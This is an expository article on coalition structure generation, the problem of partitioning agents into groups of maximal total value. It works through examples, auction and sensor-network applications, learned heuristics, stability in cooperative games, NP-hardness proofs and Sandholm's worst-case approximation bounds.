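# Coalition Structure Generation: Why It Is Hard and How Learned Methods Approximate It

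## The problem: dividing agents into groups of the highest total value

Coalition structure generation is the problem of dividing a set of agents into separate groups so that the groups' total value is as high as possible. An agent is any item that can go into a group, such as a robot, a sensor, a delivery company or a commuter. The problem belongs to cooperative game theory and multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many programs or machines acting side by side. Operations researchers call it complete set partitioning. *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (2014) gives two of their usual examples: airline crew scheduling, where every flight leg needs exactly one cockpit crew, and dividing regions into voting districts.

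In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998), Sandholm, Larson and colleagues noted that the problem had received little attention. Earlier work had mostly assumed that merging two groups never lowers their total value, which makes the problem trivial because all agents can simply be put in one group. Many algorithms have since been developed for the harder case, where merging can lower the total. In *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2026), Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues divide these into exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the best division, and heuristic algorithms, which are fast but lack that guarantee. They regard heuristics as the only practical option for large numbers of agents. Learned methods are mostly heuristics in which a program acquires its rule of thumb from examples or by trial and error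 instead of having a human expert write it.

### Definitions

Let A = {1, 2, …, n} be the set of agents. A coalition is any non-empty subset of A. A single agent counts as a coalition, and so does the whole set, which game theorists call the grand coalition. The value function v, also called the characteristic function, gives each coalition C a number v(C): the money its members can earn together, say, or the area they can keep under observation. A coalition structure is a division of A into coalitions such that every agent belongs to exactly one. Its value is the sum of the values of its coalitions. Writing Π(A) for the set of all coalition structures, the task is to find

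$$CS^* \in \arg\max_{CS \in \Pi(A)} \sum_{C \in CS} v(C).$$

The formula assumes that v(C) depends only on who is in C, not on how the other agents are grouped. Real groups often violate this assumption. In *Computational Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings give the example of markets, where the price a coalition can charge for its service depends on the competition it faces. Such games need a partition function, which gives a coalition a separate value for each way of grouping the outsiders, and they are much harder to solve. In *Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues explain that an arbitrary partition function requires checking every structure, because the value of one structure carries no information about any other, even one that shares a coalition with it. With a value function, by contrast, the same v({1,2}) counts in every structure that contains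 the pair {1,2}. Exact algorithms save most of their work by reusing such values.

The older assumption that merging never hurts is called superadditivity. It requires that v(C ∪ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D) for all disjoint coalitions C and D. The classical argument holds that almost every game is superadditive, since the members of a merged group could always act as they did when apart. Sandholm and colleagues answered that merging itself can reduce total value. Members have to communicate, competition authorities may impose penalties, and a larger group faces a harder planning problem, possibly with too little time to solve it. Someone then has to work out which mergers raise total value.

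### An example with four agents

Take four agents. Each is worth 2 alone. The pairs differ:

- {1,2} is worth 7
- {1,3} and {2,4} are worth 6 each
- {1,4} and {2,3} are worth 4 each
- {3,4} is worth 3

Every group of three is worth 8, and all four agents together are worth 10. The game isn't superadditive, because agents 3 and 4 earn a total of 4 separately but only 3 as a pair. There are fifteen coalition structures, sorted here by coalition size.

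| Sizes | Structures and their values |
|---|---|
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} = 10 |
| 3, 1 | {1,2,3},{4} = 10; {1,2,4},{3} = 10; {1,3,4},{2} = 10; {2,3,4},{1} = 10 |
| 2, 2 | {1,2},{3,4} = 10; **{1,3},{2,4} = 12**; {1,4},{2,3} = 8 |
| 2, 1, 1 | {1,2},{3},{4} = 11; {1,3},{2},{4} = 10; {2,4},{1},{3} = 10; {1,4},{2},{3} = 8; {2,3},{1},{4} = 8; {3,4},{1},{2} = 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | {1},{2},{3},{4} = 8 |

The best structure is {1,3},{2,4}, worth 12, and it does not include the most valuable pair, {1,2}. The most natural procedure therefore fails to find it. That procedure starts with every agent alone, for a total of 8, and repeatedly makes the merger that raises the total most. The first merger joins 1 and 2 and brings the total to 11. Every further merger lowers the total to 10, whether it joins 3 and 4 or adds one of them to the pair, so the procedure stops at 11. Moving one agent at a time between groups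 doesn't help either, since every such move from {1,2},{3},{4} leads to 10 or less. Reaching 12 requires first accepting a worse structure, such as {1,3},{2},{4}, which is worth 10.

Working downwards succeeds here because the best split of the grand coalition into two is also the best structure overall. With other values it can fail in the same way. If singles were worth 3, pairs 5, triples 7 and the grand coalition 11, every first split would lower the total from 11 to 10, even though four agents working alone would earn 12.

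Most authors assume that no coalition has a negative value, since statements such as "at least half of the optimum" make little sense otherwise. Sandholm and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the lowest coalition value from every coalition's value. They describe the rescaled game as equivalent to the original, but the subtraction can change which structure is best, because a structure loses the amount once for each coalition it contains. In the example above, subtracting 2 from every coalition's value leaves the grand coalition and {1,3},{2,4} tied at 8. Adding c·|C| to each v(C) avoids this problem because it raises the total value of every structure by the same c·n.

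### How fast the possibilities multiply

A set of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. The number of coalition structures is the Bell number Bₙ, named after the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. It can be built up from S(n,k), the number of ways to divide n agents into exactly k coalitions:

$$S(n,k) = k\,S(n-1,k) + S(n-1,k-1).$$

The last agent either joins one of the k coalitions that the others have formed, or the others have formed only k − 1 and it forms the kth alone. Four agents can be divided into one, two, three or four coalitions in 1, 7, 6 and 1 ways respectively, which add up to the fifteen in the table. The larger Bell numbers below come from the entry *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

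| Agents | Coalitions | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | 4,638,590,332,229,999,353 |

A computer that checked a billion structures a second would check all those for 15 agents in under two seconds. It would need more than 14 hours for 20 agents and about 147 years for 25. The number of structures for n agents, Bₙ, lies between αn^(n/2), for some positive constant α, and nⁿ, so it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power n.

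The middle column grows much more slowly than the right-hand one. A list of 33 million values fits easily into a computer's memory, and exact algorithms based on dynamic programming (solving small groups first and reusing the results) work on coalitions without listing the structures. But the middle column still doubles with each added agent. At 50 agents, a complete list would have more than 10¹⁵ values, too many to write down, let alone measure, so for large problems a formula or program has to supply the values on request. The general problem is also NP-hard, which makes a fast method for all cases unlikely.

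### When each group also gets a task

A coalition's value often depends on its task. Präntare and Heintz (2020), in *An anytime algorithm for optimal simultaneous coalition structure generation and assignment*, give the example of a hospital that forms teams of doctors and nurses. The best team depends on the patient, so a hospital that forms teams without considering the patients may form bad ones. Präntare and Heintz therefore let the value depend on both the coalition and its task. Präntare, Osipov and Eriksson (2022), in *Concise Representations and Complexity of Combinatorial Assignment Problems*, use the term "combinatorial assignment" for the general class of problems in which indivisible items are assigned to alternatives, such as agents to jobs or goods to buyers. When the goal is to maximize the total value, combinatorial assignment is the same problem as simultaneous coalition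 structure generation and assignment.

Formally there are n agents and m tasks, and v(C,t) is the value of giving task t to coalition C. A solution is an ordered list (C₁, …, Cₘ) in which every agent appears exactly once, and the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} v(C_t, t).$$

Some Cₜ may be empty, meaning no agent does task t. Each of the n agents can be assigned to any of the m tasks, so there are mⁿ solutions. In a partial assignment, some agents have not yet been assigned to a task.

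Forming the groups before assigning the tasks can give a lower total value than choosing both together. Suppose the four agents above face two tasks, and every coalition keeps its old value except that agents 1 and 4 together are worth 20 on the first task. The best combined solution assigns {1,4} to the first task and {2,3} to the second, for a total of 24. A planner who first divides the agents by their old values picks {1,3} and {2,4}, and can then only assign those two groups to tasks, for a total of 12. This loss grows without limit as the value of {1,4} on the first task increases.

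Each version of the problem can be turned into the other. Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021), in *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, convert the original problem into an assignment problem by creating as many tasks as there are agents and giving each coalition the same value on every task. Deleting the empty groups from an optimal assignment and ignoring the order of the rest gives an optimal coalition structure. To convert in the other direction, one treats the tasks as extra agents. Präntare and Heintz illustrate this by putting students and course projects into one set and giving the value minus infinity to any coalition that doesn't contain exactly one project, which keeps such coalitions out of any sensible solution.

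Both conversions are correct, but both make the search larger. Four agents have 15 coalition structures, but the converted problem has 4⁴ = 256 assignments. The best structure appears twelve times, since {1,3} can take any of four tasks and {2,4} any of the remaining three. An assignment algorithm that doesn't test for such duplicates may go through all of them. Ten agents have 115,975 structures and ten billion assignments. In the reverse conversion, ten students can be assigned to five projects in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways. Treating the students and projects as fifteen "agents" gives 1.38 billion coalition structures, of which only about one in 142 is valid.

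Algorithms for the original problem fit assignment badly for reasons besides size. Präntare and Heintz (2021), in *Hybrid Dynamic Programming for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*, point out that these algorithms ignore the order of the coalitions, exclude empty ones, and consider structures with any number of coalitions when only those with m are wanted. The values also cause difficulties. If the merging procedure of the four-agent example is applied to the student problem, each student starts alone, without a project, so the total is minus infinity until every student has a project. Until then, the totals can't be used to tell which mergers are good. So although the two problems are equally hard in theory, an algorithm that does well on one may be close to useless on the other, and results for the two can't simply be pooled.

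### Learning the values and learning to solve

*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) describes the usual approach of computing the coalition values and then searching for the best division of the agents. Machine learning can be used at either step, so a paper with "learning" in its title may concern either one.

In the first case, the values are unknown. For example, a company might have seen some of its teams at work and want to predict how others would do. It learns an estimate of v, but still has to find the best structure. In the second case, v is already available as a table, a formula or a program that computes it, and the only difficulty is the search. Learning is then used to make the search faster.

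The two kinds of learning fail differently. Suppose someone estimates the value of the pair {2,4} in the four-agent example at 4.5, when its true value is 6. The structure {1,3},{2,4} then appears to be worth 10.5, so an exact algorithm returns {1,2},{3},{4}, whose true value is 11. The merging procedure also ended at 11, but it had the correct values and searched poorly. Researchers usually measure a solver by its optimality ratio, the value of the solution it found divided by the value of the best one. Against the true values, both failures score 11/12, or about 0.92. Against the estimated values, the exact algorithm scores 1. A high ratio on a given value function therefore does not measure how well that function describes the real teams.

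Both kinds of learning need training data, the examples from which a program adjusts itself. For learning values, an example is a coalition and its observed result. For learning to solve, it may be a partial assignment and the highest total that can still be reached from it, which someone has to compute first. The program is often a neural network, a function made of layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the outputs come close to those in the examples. Präntare, Appelgren and colleagues (2022) caution in *Learning Heuristics for Combinatorial Assignment Problems by Optimally Solving Subproblems* that matching the examples closely does not provide an approximation guarantee, which is a proof that the result always reaches a stated fraction of the optimum.

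Reinforcement learning does not need correct answers to learn from. The program makes a series of choices, receives a reward, and shifts towards choices that have brought more reward. The rule it learns for choosing what to do based on what it observes is called its policy. In combinatorial assignment, the program can choose a task for each agent in turn, with the final total as the reward. This imposes an order on the agents that the problem itself does not have. *SOLO*, a paper that combines reinforcement learning with planning, warns that learned policies do well on average but that small deviations can do substantial harm in combinatorial problems. In the four-agent example, an early mistake can do such harm because once a policy has permanently put agents 1 and 2 together, no later choice can bring the total above 11.

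## Where the problem arises: auctions, sensor networks and cooperative games

The best-documented application of coalition structure generation is the combinatorial auction, where the agents are the goods for sale. Bidders can offer a price for a set of goods, called a bundle or package, as well as for single goods. This matters when goods are worth more together than apart. An airline that buys a take-off slot also needs a landing slot at its destination, and if it must bid for them separately, it may pay for one it can't use. The survey *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) traces the formal idea to a 1982 proposal by Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin for allocating runway slots at congested airports.

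### Choosing the winning bids

Once the bids are in, the auctioneer has to decide which to accept. *The Winner Determination Problem* (Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm) defines this task as finding the allocation of goods to bidders that maximizes the sum of their reported values. Each good can go to at most one bidder, and the auctioneer may keep some goods. A coalition here is a bundle of goods, and its value is the highest price that any bidder offers for it.

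Take three goods, A, B and C, and five bids:

1. {A,B,C} for 13
2. {A,B} for 10
3. {B,C} for 9
4. {A} for 6
5. {C} for 4

An auctioneer who takes the highest bid first sells everything for 13. Accepting bids 2 and 5 brings in 14, and the best choice, bids 3 and 4, brings in 15. To find it with standard software, let xⱼ be 1 if the auctioneer accepts bid j and 0 otherwise, and solve

$$\max\; 13x_1 + 10x_2 + 9x_3 + 6x_4 + 4x_5$$

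subject to one constraint for each good:

$$x_1+x_2+x_4 \le 1 \;(A), \qquad x_1+x_2+x_3 \le 1 \;(B), \qquad x_1+x_3+x_5 \le 1 \;(C).$$

This is an integer linear program, which means the objective and constraints are linear and the variables are whole numbers. Of the 32 ways to accept or reject five bids, nine satisfy the constraints. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the program is identical to the one for weighted set packing, the problem of choosing non-overlapping sets from a list to maximize their total weight.

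The general problem requires a value for every subset. Three goods have seven bundles, and two of them, {B} and {A,C}, received no bids. If those two are valued at 0, the five coalition structures are worth 15 ({A},{B,C}), 14 ({A,B},{C}), 13 ({A,B,C}), 10 ({A},{B},{C}) and 0 ({A,C},{B}). The best is {A},{B,C}, the same answer as in the auction, and any unsold good goes into a coalition worth 0. But an auction of 20 goods with 100 bids needs only 100 variables, while a full table would have 1,048,575 entries, nearly all zero.

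The auctioneer can safely leave out bundles that received no bids, but a solver for the general problem cannot safely leave out any coalition. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, observe that ignoring even one coalition can make the result arbitrarily worse, because that coalition may be worth far more than all the others.

In an auction, the bidders decide what goes on the short list. *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* (2025) considers a bidder who may submit only a limited number of packages and has forecast several possible sets of prices. If the limit is at least the number of forecasts, the bidder can submit the most profitable package for each. If the limit is lower, choosing the packages is itself an optimisation problem. A valuable bundle can't win if no one submits it, however well the auctioneer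 solves the program.

The bidding rules determine which version of the problem the auctioneer faces. Under OR bidding, a bidder is willing to win any number of their non-overlapping bids, so only the best price for each bundle matters. Under XOR bidding, each bidder can win at most one of their bids. If bids 3 and 4 come from the same bidder, they can't both win, and the best total drops to 14. Under XOR, the auctioneer therefore has to track who gets each bundle, as in combinatorial assignment, with the bidders as the tasks.

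Winner determination is NP-hard and hard to approximate in general. *Pricing Valid Cuts for Price-Match Equilibria*, a 2025 paper on auction prices, adds that many practical auctions are small enough that this is of little concern.

### Auctions in use

Auctions allowed bids on packages before there was a theory of them. In 1922 the US government auctioned 70 residence sites in Alameda, California, and accepted bids on all of them together as well as on single sites. The winning bids on single sites totaled $164,243.50, but after an appeal they lost to an offer of $350,000 for all the sites.

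Palacios-Huerta and colleagues survey only auctions that organisations have actually run, with details in *Online Appendix B* (2024). Chilean authorities, for example, have bought school meals by combinatorial auction since 1997, spending about $500 million a year to feed some 2.5 million children. According to the appendix, the auctions saved around 20%. Bidders elsewhere used packages much less.

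| Auction | What bidders could combine | How far they did so |
|---|---|---|
| London buses, 1995–2001 | Bus routes | Most bidders made a package bid when seven or more routes were on offer, at discounts of 5–8% |
| School meals in Chile, from 1997 | Geographical areas | Winning packages typically covered three areas |
| Freight by truck for large companies, 1992–2002 | Shipping lanes | Packages covered less than 10% of lanes |
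| Supplies for Mars, Inc., 2000–2002 | Materials | Packages typically made up less than 5% of bids |
| Snow removal in Denmark, 2013 | 97 road contracts | Five of 103 suppliers made package bids |

At Mars, more than 80% of bids used other options, such as discount schedules, when the auction allowed them. Many buyers also impose their own rules. The Chilean authorities, for example, limit how many areas one supplier can serve and how many suppliers can win in a region. Under such limits, whether a bundle can win depends on which other bundles win, and the standard problem does not include this kind of constraint. So these auctions are good evidence that organisations solve winner determination in practice, but weaker evidence that they need to solve pure set packing over large numbers of overlapping bundles.

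A more recent case comes from cryptocurrency trading. On CoW Protocol, a user states which asset to sell and which to buy, and specialised traders called solvers compete to carry out the order. The agents are orders, and a coalition is a batch of orders that one solver executes together. Batching can create value because two users may want opposite trades, or because several orders can share a transaction fee. Canidio and Henneke (2024), who both work at CoW Protocol, report in *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* that it handled $11.2 billion of trades on the Ethereum blockchain in September 2025. Until that year, a single solver won each batch. In summer 2025 the company began to replace this system with an auction in which solvers bid on single orders and on groups, and the change was still under way that October.

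*CIP-67*, which proposed the change, used about 35,000 past auctions from February and March 2025 to compare the single-winner rule with the new rule and with a version that ran a full search for the best combination. The company's description, *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction*, states that the auction maximises the traders' surplus subject to computational limits, so the combination it selects may not be the best one.

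### Sensors that belong to several coalitions

In a sensor network, the agents are devices such as cameras or radars that form groups to follow targets. Dang, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Efficient Data Fusion in Multi-Sensor Networks*, model a network that watches a wide area. Each sensor either sleeps or points in one of several directions. The coalition for a target consists of all the sensors that can see it from their current directions, so the sensors form coalitions indirectly, by choosing where to point.

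Dang and colleagues suggest measuring a coalition's value by Fisher information, which expresses how precisely a set of observations determines an unknown quantity, here the target's position. For a single coordinate with normally distributed errors, it is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a sensor with an error variance of 1/4 provides information of 4. If two such sensors have independent errors, their values add up to 8.

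Errors are often correlated, however, because the sensors have already exchanged estimates or rely on the same assumptions about how the target moves. With a correlation of 1/3, the two sensors together provide only 6. Dang and colleagues therefore require two things of the value v(C,t) of having the sensors in C track target t. Adding a sensor never lowers it, and

$$v(C \cup D, t) \le v(C,t) + v(D,t).$$

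The second condition is called subadditivity. In the standard problem it would make the answer trivial, since every agent would do best alone. Here it doesn't, because two groups that watch the same target can't each collect a reward for it. The difficulty is deciding where each sensor should point.

If a sensor's field of view contains two targets, the sensor belongs to both coalitions. Suppose sensor 1 can see targets t₁ and t₂ at once, while sensor 2 has to choose between them. Sensor 1 alone provides information of 4 on t₁ and 3 on t₂, and sensor 2 alone provides 4 or 2. Together they provide 6 on t₁ or 4 on t₂. Keeping a sensor awake costs 1. With sensor 1 awake, there are three options:

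| Sensor 2 | Information on t₁ | Information on t₂ | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watches t₁ | 6 | 3 | 2 | **7** |
| watches t₂ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| sleeps | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The best choice produces the coalitions {1,2} for t₁ and {1} for t₂. A model with disjoint coalitions would have to ignore one of sensor 1's two observations, and the best total it could reach would be 5. The overlap also explains why Dang and colleagues subtract the costs once per sensor instead of including them in the coalition values. Their objective is

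$$\sum_{j} v(C_j,t_j) - \sum_{i} c_i,$$

where cᵢ is the cost of sensor i in its chosen state. If each coalition paid for its own members, sensor 1 would pay twice, and the best option would appear to be worth 6.

Algorithms that search through partitions of the agents therefore don't fit this problem. They do fit if each sensor can observe only one target at a time, because the problem is then a combinatorial assignment with the targets as tasks. The same issue arises in cognitive radio, where devices share measurements to find unused frequencies. *Distributed Cooperative Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) notes that most earlier methods put each device in a single group, and it allows a device to join several.

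The two conditions on the values make the search much easier. Dang and colleagues tested a simple procedure that first fixes the sensor and direction with the highest net value, then repeatedly makes the best addition. They proved that, for n sensors, the optimum is at most n times the procedure's result. In tests with 4 to 20 sensors and as many targets, the optimum averaged less than 1.01 times the procedure's result. For these tests, they drew the values of single sensors at random, then generated values for larger groups that met the two conditions. They left tests on real tracking data to future work.

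There is little documented use of sensor coalitions. The project had industrial partners, including BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which indicates commercial interest but not deployment. *Agent-Based Sensor Coalition formation* describes large sensor networks for military operations, disaster response and border surveillance as "envisioned".

### Games in which the agents have their own interests

Goods and sensors have no say in how someone groups them. Companies and people do, and for them finding the best structure is only part of the work. Sandholm and colleagues divide coalition formation into three activities:

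1. dividing the agents into coalitions, which is coalition structure generation
2. solving each coalition's own problem, by pooling its members' tasks and resources
3. dividing the proceeds among the members

When delivery companies share their rounds, a coalition's value might be the money its members earn minus the cost of driving. Calculating that value requires planning joint routes for their parcels and vans, so choosing a coalition structure depends on route planning. Sandholm and colleagues allow v(C), the value of coalition C, to be the value of either the best possible plan or the best plan the members can find with limited computing time. Under the second definition, better route-planning software changes the value function and may change which structure is best.

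The third activity also affects the first, since a company will choose its partners by what it expects to receive. In the four-agent example of the previous section, the best structure was {1,3},{2,4}, worth 12, and the most valuable pair was {1,2}, worth 7. Suppose every coalition shares its value equally among its members. Each agent receives 3 in the best structure, but agents 1 and 2 can get 3.5 each by leaving to form a pair. Agents 3 and 4 are then better off alone, with 2 each, than as a pair, with 1.5 each. The result is {1,2},{3},{4}, worth 11, which is the only structure that no group of agents would want to leave under equal sharing.

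A different division keeps the best structure together. If agents 1 and 2 receive 3.5 each and agents 3 and 4 receive 2.5 each, both pairs still pay out exactly the 6 they earn, and no group can earn more by leaving. Game theorists say that such an outcome is in the core. Writing xᵢ for agent i's payment, the core requires that each coalition in the structure pays out exactly its value and that

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

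Rahwan and colleagues point out that an outcome can be in the core only if its coalition structure has the highest possible total value. In a core outcome, the members of each coalition in an optimal structure must together receive at least that coalition's value. The payments must therefore add up to at least the optimal total, which is more than any suboptimal structure produces.

The reverse does not hold, because an optimal structure may have no stable division. In one three-agent game, each agent earns 0 alone, any pair earns 6 together, and all three earn 7 together. The grand coalition is optimal, but each pair must receive at least 6 to have no reason to leave. Adding these three requirements counts every agent twice, so the payments must total at least 9, and only 7 is available. If agents 1 and 2 break away and take 3 each, agent 3 can offer agent 1 a payment of 4 and keep 2. Agent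 2 can then make a similar offer, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. An outside subsidy of 2 would make the grand coalition stable, with 3 for each agent.

Researchers use two ratios to measure how much value is lost to self-interest. The price of anarchy is the value of the worst stable structure divided by that of the best structure overall, and the price of stability uses the best stable structure instead. Under equal sharing, the four-agent example has only one stable structure, so both ratios are 11/12. These ratios matter a great deal when independent companies can leave a coalition, but not when a hospital assigns its own staff or a firm directs its own robots, because the owner can impose the best structure.

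Auctioneers face this problem when they compute payments. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism charges each winner the loss that their presence causes the other bidders, which gives bidders a reason to report their true values. To compute these charges, the auctioneer solves winner determination once with all the bidders and once more for each winner, with that winner removed. Suppose the five bids in the three-good auction come from five bidders. The winner of {B,C} pays 8 and the winner of {A} pays 5, or 13 in total. But the losing bidders for {A,B} and {C} were willing to pay 14 between them, so they and the seller would all gain from renegotiating. Governments that sell radio spectrum often use payment rules that select an outcome in the core, which here would raise the winners' total payment to at least 14.

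CoW Protocol applies a weaker test. Its auction rejects a batched bid if some order in the batch would receive less than it would from an available bid on that order alone. This protects single orders but not smaller groups within a batch. Canidio and Henneke model such protection, in one version with two traders and two solvers, where the highest bidder on a single order wins and pays its bid. Each trader receives more than in separate auctions of the same kind, but the total market value the traders receive is sometimes lower than when one solver wins the whole batch.

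### Disaster response and delivery sharing

Papers on coalition structure generation often begin with two applications that are much less well supported. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) opens with delivery companies that share deliveries and hundreds of rescuers who have to form teams quickly. In the rescue example, the agents are the rescuers, and a coalition's value measures how well it carries out rescues or evacuations. That value plausibly depends on which site the team goes to, which calls for combinatorial assignment. It may also depend on the other teams if they need the same roads or equipment, and then a value function is no longer enough.

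Their experiments include benchmarks named after disaster response and electric vehicle allocation. Both generate coalition values from rules instead of taking them from real rescues or vehicles, so good results show how an algorithm handles values of that kind but are little evidence of how it would perform in an emergency. In a paper from November 2026, Taguelmimt and colleagues again cite delivery companies, disaster response and sensors as motivation and test on common value distributions. Rahwan and colleagues add virtual power plants and bulk purchasing to the list, but call these "potential applications" and describe the abstract problem as only a first step towards real solutions.

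Präntare and Heintz came closer to a working application in *An Anytime Algorithm for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*, where they used their algorithm to assign armies (the agents) to regions of the map (the tasks) in the commercial strategy game *Europa Universalis 4*. The algorithm found optimal assignments for small sets of armies while the game was running.

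## In what sense the problem is NP-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists count such algorithms as fast. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that is itself in NP is NP-complete. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, which is to say that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow shares this belief but does not expect a proof soon, as he writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*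 (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

NP contains only yes-or-no problems, so we first turn coalition structure generation into one. Given the coalition values and a number q, is there a coalition structure worth at least q? Finding the best structure is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing the best structure's value with q gives the answer. The question is in NP if each coalition's value can be computed in polynomial time, because a structure worth at least q proves that the answer is yes, and checking it requires adding at most n values. This condition doesn't always hold. If a coalition's value depends on the best joint delivery route for its members, computing even one value is NP-hard.

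### A reduction from exact cover

To prove a problem NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. This translation is called a reduction. A convenient starting point is exact cover by three-element sets. The input is a set of n elements, where n is a multiple of three, and a list of triples of these elements. The question is whether some of the listed triples together contain every element exactly once.

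For the translation, turn each element into an agent. Give every listed triple the value 1 and every other coalition the value 0. The value of a coalition structure is then the number of listed triples in it. Since coalitions in a structure don't overlap, that number is at most n/3, and it reaches n/3 exactly when the answer to the original question is yes:

- If an exact cover exists, its n/3 triples form a coalition structure worth n/3.
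- If a structure is worth n/3, it contains n/3 listed triples that don't overlap. Together they have n members, so they contain every element once.

With six elements and the triples {1,2,3}, {1,4,5} and {3,4,6}, any two triples share an element, so no structure is worth more than 1 and there is no exact cover. Adding {2,3,6} makes the structure {1,4,5},{2,3,6} worth 2, which is 6/3, and these two triples are an exact cover. An algorithm that always found the best structure in polynomial time could therefore decide whether any list of triples contains an exact cover, and so could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

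Sandholm and colleagues used the same values in their 1999 proof but started from set packing, which asks whether a list of sets of any size contains q sets that don't overlap. Exact cover by triples is the special case in which all the sets have three elements and q is n/3. Starting from triples also shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if every value is 0 or 1 and no coalition of more than three agents has a positive value. But if only single agents and pairs can have a positive value, the problem is maximum-weight matching, for which Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965.

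### Why the length of the input matters

A dynamic programming algorithm finds the best coalition structure in about 3ⁿ steps. If the input is a table of all 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, this is a polynomial running time, because

$$3^n = (2^n)^{\log_2 3} \approx (2^n)^{1.585},$$

which is less than the square of the number of entries. Präntare and colleagues make the same calculation for combinatorial assignment with m tasks, where the table has m·2ⁿ entries and the algorithm takes about m·3ⁿ steps. So a polynomial-time algorithm appears to solve an NP-hard problem, which would prove that P = NP.

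The NP-hardness result doesn't contradict the polynomial bound for dynamic programming, because the two use different inputs. An exact cover question with 30 elements and 100 triples takes 300 numbers to write down, and the reduction adds only the rule that every coalition not among the triples is worth 0. A full table of the same values would have 1,073,741,823 entries. A reduction has to run in polynomial time, so it can't write out a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Dynamic programming needs about 206 trillion steps for 30 agents with either input, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the size of the short description.

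The NP-hardness therefore concerns value functions with a short description, such as a list of the coalitions worth more than 0, a formula or a program. Sandholm and colleagues point out that dynamic programming takes the same number of steps however few coalitions the list contains. In an auction of 40 goods with ten bids, it would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ steps, although there are only 1,024 ways to accept or reject the bids.

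Nor does the word "polynomial" make the full-table version easy in practice. At 25 agents, 3ⁿ is already about 847 billion.

### When the solver can only ask for values

Sometimes the solver has neither a table of coalition values nor a short description of them, and must obtain each value separately, for example from a simulation or a trial run. Sandholm and colleagues proved that when values are non-negative but otherwise arbitrary, an algorithm has to see every coalition to guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, however small. This requirement concerns the number of values obtained rather than computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

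A coalition whose value hasn't been queried may be worth far more than all the others, so an algorithm can't safely ignore it. The algorithm also can't safely choose a structure that contains it. Suppose a deterministic algorithm guarantees at least a fraction c of the optimum. Let the grand coalition be worth 1, agent 1 alone be worth c/2, and every other coalition be worth 0. Suppose the algorithm stops without querying the value of some coalition C.

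- If the structure it returns does not contain C, change v(C) to 2/c. The returned structure is still worth at most 1, but the optimum is now at least 2/c, so the algorithm reaches at most c/2 of it.
- If the structure it returns contains C, change v(C) to 0. If C is the grand coalition, the returned structure is now worth nothing, although a structure with agent 1 alone would earn c/2. If C is any other coalition, the returned structure is worth at most c/2, and the grand coalition is worth 1.

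The algorithm never asked about C, so it returns the same structure after the change as before. The guarantee fails in every case.

Seeing every coalition is also enough for a weak guarantee. The search goes through all structures with at most two coalitions. These are the grand coalition and every split of the agents into some coalition and its complement. The 2ⁿ − 2 smaller coalitions form 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 complementary pairs, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures in all. Let M be the highest value of any coalition. The search finds a structure worth at least M, because the most valuable coalition appears in one of them and its complement has no negative value. The optimal structure CS* has at most n coalitions, each worth at most M, so

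$$V(CS^*) \le n\,M \le n \cdot (\text{value of the best structure found}).$$

The search therefore guarantees at least 1/n of the optimum. This bound can't be improved for three or more agents. If every agent is worth 1 alone and every other coalition is worth 0, the optimum is n, and no structure with at most two coalitions is worth more than 1.

Agent 1 belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, and each structure contains only one of them, so it takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures to include every coalition.

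In the four-agent example, the search examines eight structures. The grand coalition and the four splits into a triple and a single agent are all worth 10. The three splits into pairs are worth 10, 12 and 8. The search returns {1,3},{2,4}, which is the optimum at 12, although the bound guarantees only a value of at least 3. If the search skipped that structure, the best of the other seven would be worth 10, and none of them includes {1,3} or {2,4}. If {1,3} were worth 1,000 instead of 6, a result of 10 would be about 1% of the optimum. To include both pairs without examining them together, the search would need two more structures, {1,3},{2},{4} and {2,4},{1},{3}, for a total of nine.

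Sandholm and colleagues found that examining one more structure, the one in which every agent is alone, roughly doubles the guarantee, to 2/n. Let B be the value of the best structure found so far. The agents who are alone in the optimal structure are also alone in this new one, so together they are worth at most B. Every other coalition in the optimal structure has at least two members and is also worth at most B. The optimal structure is therefore worth at most n/2 times B, with n/2 rounded up. For four agents, examining nine structures guarantees at least half of the optimal value.

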